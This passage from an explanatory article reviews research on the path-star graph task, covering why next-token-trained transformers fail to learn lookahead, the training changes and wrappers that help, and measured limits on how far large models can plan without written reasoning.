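| 7 | 25 | Trace the arm back from 18 |
| 7, 25 | 9 | Look up the link that starts at 25 |
| 7, 25, 9 | 18 | Look up the link that starts at 9 |

A model soon learns to predict every node except the first by looking up the next link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. After that, only predicting the first node can still train the model to trace an arm backwards.

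That is a weak signal, because the model has to get the whole trace right before its prediction improves. Suppose the trace takes four steps and the network could learn any of ten operations at each. There are 10,000 combinations, and a combination with three correct operations predicts the first node no better than one with none correct. Training therefore provides no feedback when the network is close to the solution.

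To see how hard the first node is to learn, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that node. It still scored at about chance, with 50.2% for two arms and 18.9% for five. The shortcut therefore seems to remove the help that the model could have gotten from learning to predict the later nodes, rather than make the first node itself harder to learn.

### Results with small models

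For the main experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy in percent. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Follows any arm it is put on | Trained to write the path backwards | Trained to predict all nodes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
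| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 49.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 19.4 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, accuracy on a graph with d arms was close to 1/d, the rate expected from guessing. A smaller transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, did about the same. But when the experimenters started the model on a random arm, it followed that arm almost perfectly, whether or not the arm led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 arms, where even fitting the training data was difficult.

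Snowballing errors cannot explain these failures. When the experimenters gave the smaller transformer the correct first node, it completed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any loss of accuracy.

Writing the path backwards turns every step into a simple lookup, and with this change GPT-2 Large solved all five kinds of graph. This shows that the network can handle the task and that the training data contain enough information. But the experimenters had to know that working backwards was the right approach.

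The researchers trained a model to predict all the nodes at once by replacing the earlier correct nodes with blanks, which made the shortcut impossible. Its predictions became accurate for the later nodes first, as one would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the goal. This is good evidence that the shortcut was part of the problem, but the method failed on the larger graphs, and the smaller transformer learned only the easiest graph.

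Later experiments have reproduced the basic failure. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* found that accuracy under next-token training stayed at 50% on graphs with two arms. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also found that next-token training left accuracy at 1/d on graphs with d arms.

### Whether a wrapper can rescue the model

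Bachmann and Nagarajan write that a failure of this kind "cannot be solved post-hoc". Their results suggest a test of this claim, in which a wrapper starts the model on each arm in turn, lets it follow the arm to the end, and stops when the last node is the goal. They did not run this test, but its outcome follows from simple arithmetic.

The correct arm is equally likely to be the first one tried, the second, or any other up to the d-th. The average number of tries is therefore

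(1 + 2 + … + d)/d = (d + 1)/2

That is 3 tries for five arms and 5.5 for ten. GPT-2 Large followed at least 99.7% of arms correctly on the four smaller kinds of graph, so the combined system would find nearly every path on those graphs. It would fail on graphs with 20 arms, because the model had not learned to follow those arms.

A wrapper can solve the problem only by doing the planning itself, as in the five-path example earlier, while the model just looks up links. A short program could also look up the links, and it could find the path faster by tracing back from the goal.

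This kind of rescue also becomes impractical when a problem contains several such choices. Suppose a route passes through m junctions with d exits each, only one exit at each junction is right, and the wrapper can check only whether the route ends at the goal. There are d^m possible routes, or about 9.8 million for ten junctions with five exits each, and the wrapper would try half of them on average. If it could check each choice immediately, it would need only about 30 tries, but that would require knowing which exit leads to the goal.

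Even partial knowledge would help a great deal. A model that chose the right exit 60% of the time would get all ten right about once in 165 attempts.

A model can also learn to do the trial and error itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) trains models on random walks through a star graph, a simplified version of how reasoning models explore, backtrack and restart. Such a model would not need a wrapper program to try the arms, but unguided exploration would still take longer as the number of choices grew.

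### Changing the training instead

Small changes to the training can make the task learnable. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, traces the failure to too much supervision, since the correct earlier nodes make most of the predictions trivial. The proposed remedies all give the model easier versions of the backward trace:

- The experimenter can hide some of the earlier nodes during training. If 25 is hidden in the small graph, the model has to find 9 by going back one link from 18, which is part of the trace it needs for 25.
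- The question can name any node on the arm instead of always the last one. If it names 9, the model only has to go back one link to find 25.
- Training can mix arms of different lengths, so that the model learns short traces before long ones.
- The model can train on branching trees and then face ordinary path-star graphs in the test.

These methods all worked on small graphs, but none worked reliably on larger ones. Results also depended on details that have little to do with planning. For example, models could learn the task when each arm's links appeared in order in the list, even with links from other arms in between. Naming any node on the arm worked well in Frydenlund's own setup but succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with settings closer to the original experiment.

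Frydenlund concludes that Bachmann and Nagarajan's claims about next-token prediction are unfounded or at least very limited. The results do show that next-token training can teach this kind of lookahead. But the remedies change the examples or the training objective, so they don't contradict the narrower finding that a model trained in the ordinary way on the original examples learns to guess.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning at all. In one experiment, the model had to match the first node of each arm with the last before writing the path. Matching them requires no choice between arms, yet the model learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. It could often name the right first node but could not find the other end of that arm. The main difficulty therefore seems to be following a chain of links without writing it down. That is still lookahead, but much simpler than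 planning in Sokoban, where moves interfere with one another.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* by mixing easy and hard cases. They trained small transformers to choose the next node on the way to a goal in more varied graphs. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and training on them did not prepare the model for harder cases. When the training graphs required every lookahead from 1 to 20 steps equally often, a six-layer model became almost perfect. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could also manage 13 and 14, but no more.

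The researchers then found that the trained model stored, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merged these sets. For example, if node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, merging them adds node 5 to node 1's set. In principle, each layer can double the distance covered, so five layers could cover 32 steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar doubling for a transformer that carries out depth-first search.

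Saparov and colleagues' models became much less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew, and making the models larger did not help. Training them to write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still struggled on larger graphs. All these models were tiny by current standards, and the paper leaves open whether much larger ones would do better.

Other training objectives also give mixed results. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens had perfect accuracy, while models failed when trained to predict several tokens exactly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model that learns to predict its own next internal state scored close to 100% on every graph shape tested.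 Diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in any order, reached near-perfect accuracy in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, although some runs never found the backward solution.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty getting started. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested existing methods on graphs with ten arms of length ten, and they failed because the model never earned a reward. A model that could already follow an arm would guess the right one one time in ten and earn some reward. But that reward would mostly indicate which first node was right, and GPT-2 Large could not learn the task from that information even when it had the correct answer every time. Starting with easy cases may help here too. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can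 learn depth-first search from rewards alone if it trains on trees one level deep and then two.

The failure also disappears when the graph is in the model's weights instead of its prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, each model memorised the individual links of one graph of up to 50,000 nodes and practised on some of its paths. The models could then choose the first node on paths they had never practised, with up to 100% accuracy. While memorising the links, they had given nodes on the same arm similar internal representations, so they could find the first node by picking the neighbour of the start that most resembled the goal. This might help a model plan in a familiar setting, such as a city that appears often in its training data, but it is less likely to help with a problem the model first sees in its prompt.

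### How far ahead models can plan silently

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested much larger models to find out how much planning a model can do without writing any of it down where people could monitor it. The models had to name only the first node on the correct arm, without written reasoning. Each trained model saw graphs of a single depth (the number of nodes on an arm after the start), so it could not learn from easier cases first.

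The table shows the greatest depth at which each model did better than guessing, for at least one number of arms between two and ten.

| Model | Training examples | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt without examples | none | 5 |
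| GPT-5.4, prompt with three examples | none | 7 |

Larger models handled many arms better but gained little depth. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the larger models trained on far fewer examples. Xu and colleagues say more data might raise the limit, but they doubt it, because accuracy usually fell from near-perfect to guessing with one additional step. Seven steps is also a generous estimate of what GPT-5.4 can do reliably. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect accuracy), it averaged 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six.

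The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Bachmann and Nagarajan largely agree, although Xu and colleagues say that their small transformer's success at depth three contradicts the other study's report of complete failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan counted the start node, so their shortest paths, with five nodes, had a depth of four. Xu and colleagues' transformer failed at that depth too. Bachmann and Nagarajan also say in their appendix that a model can learn very short paths.

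Models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, yet the best models trained at depth five could solve some graphs at depth eight. These models could evidently carry out a longer trace than they could have learned from final answers alone. On graphs deeper than those in training, models often answered with a node on the correct arm but too far along it, such as 9 instead of 25 in the small graph. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently traced back from the goal but stopped too early.

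The limit disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the trace, listing each node from the goal back to the first node. All the language models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at depth 20, the greatest depth tested. This shows that the models could easily carry out the strategy in writing, but not that they would have found it on their own, because the experimenters had supplied it.

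The small transformer could then learn to carry out some of the written strategy without writing it out. When the experimenters gradually removed the written nodes during training, it learned to solve graphs of depth six without them, but only if the graphs had two arms. With three or more arms, it got no further than depth three.

### From small graphs to large models

These experiments show that a model can fit its training data perfectly, have all the information it needs, and still not learn to plan. They also show that the training method, rather than the network, can be the cause. The path-star task is enough to support both conclusions because each needs only one clear example.

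The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in large models. The task removes every clue that might help, while real problems usually have some, such as which road heads in the right direction. Ordinary text also contains many easy and hard versions of the same problem, the kind of mixture that helped Saparov and colleagues' models. On binary trees, where the link-following shortcut does not work, *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* found that next-token training improved with scale.

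Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects story-writing, where an author may have to plan a twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it, but they did not test this. They did find that a model learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when it had to predict all the digits of the answer at once. This suggests that ordinary training can be inefficient on more familiar tasks, which is a much milder problem than learning nothing.

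The limit on silent planning is better supported for large models, because Xu and colleagues tested some directly. But they measured it on only one kind of graph, and newer models may be able to plan further ahead silently. The limit also applies only when a model cannot write out its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on formal planning problems, described earlier, show how much more a model can do with written reasoning.

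### Matching the wrapper to the failure

Before choosing an inference-time method, it helps to know whether the model lacks a strategy, has one that is too long to carry out without writing down the steps, or has one but makes mistakes carrying it out. Path-finding tests can help distinguish these cases.

| What is wrong | What tests would show | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no strategy | Accuracy stays near guessing even on short problems, but rises sharply once someone supplies the right first step | Trying every option with an outside check, a worked example of the strategy, a conventional solver or more training |
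| The strategy is too long to run silently | Accuracy drops beyond a certain depth, but recovers when the model writes out its steps | Step-by-step reasoning |
| The model makes mistakes while carrying out the strategy | Accuracy falls gradually as the written solution gets longer | Checking steps, backtracking or voting |

Voting would not help a model without a strategy. Asking it to criticise its own answer probably would not either, unless it could at least detect that its path ended at the wrong node. Trying every option works only if there are few options or something outside the model can narrow them down.

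A model that writes out its steps may also need help checking them. If it makes an error on 1% of steps, it completes a 20-step trace correctly only 82% of the time, but a program can check every step of a written trace. If the model works backwards from the goal, the program only has to confirm that each link is in the list, because only one link leads into each node. If the model works forwards, the same check would accept the first step of every arm, including the wrong ones.
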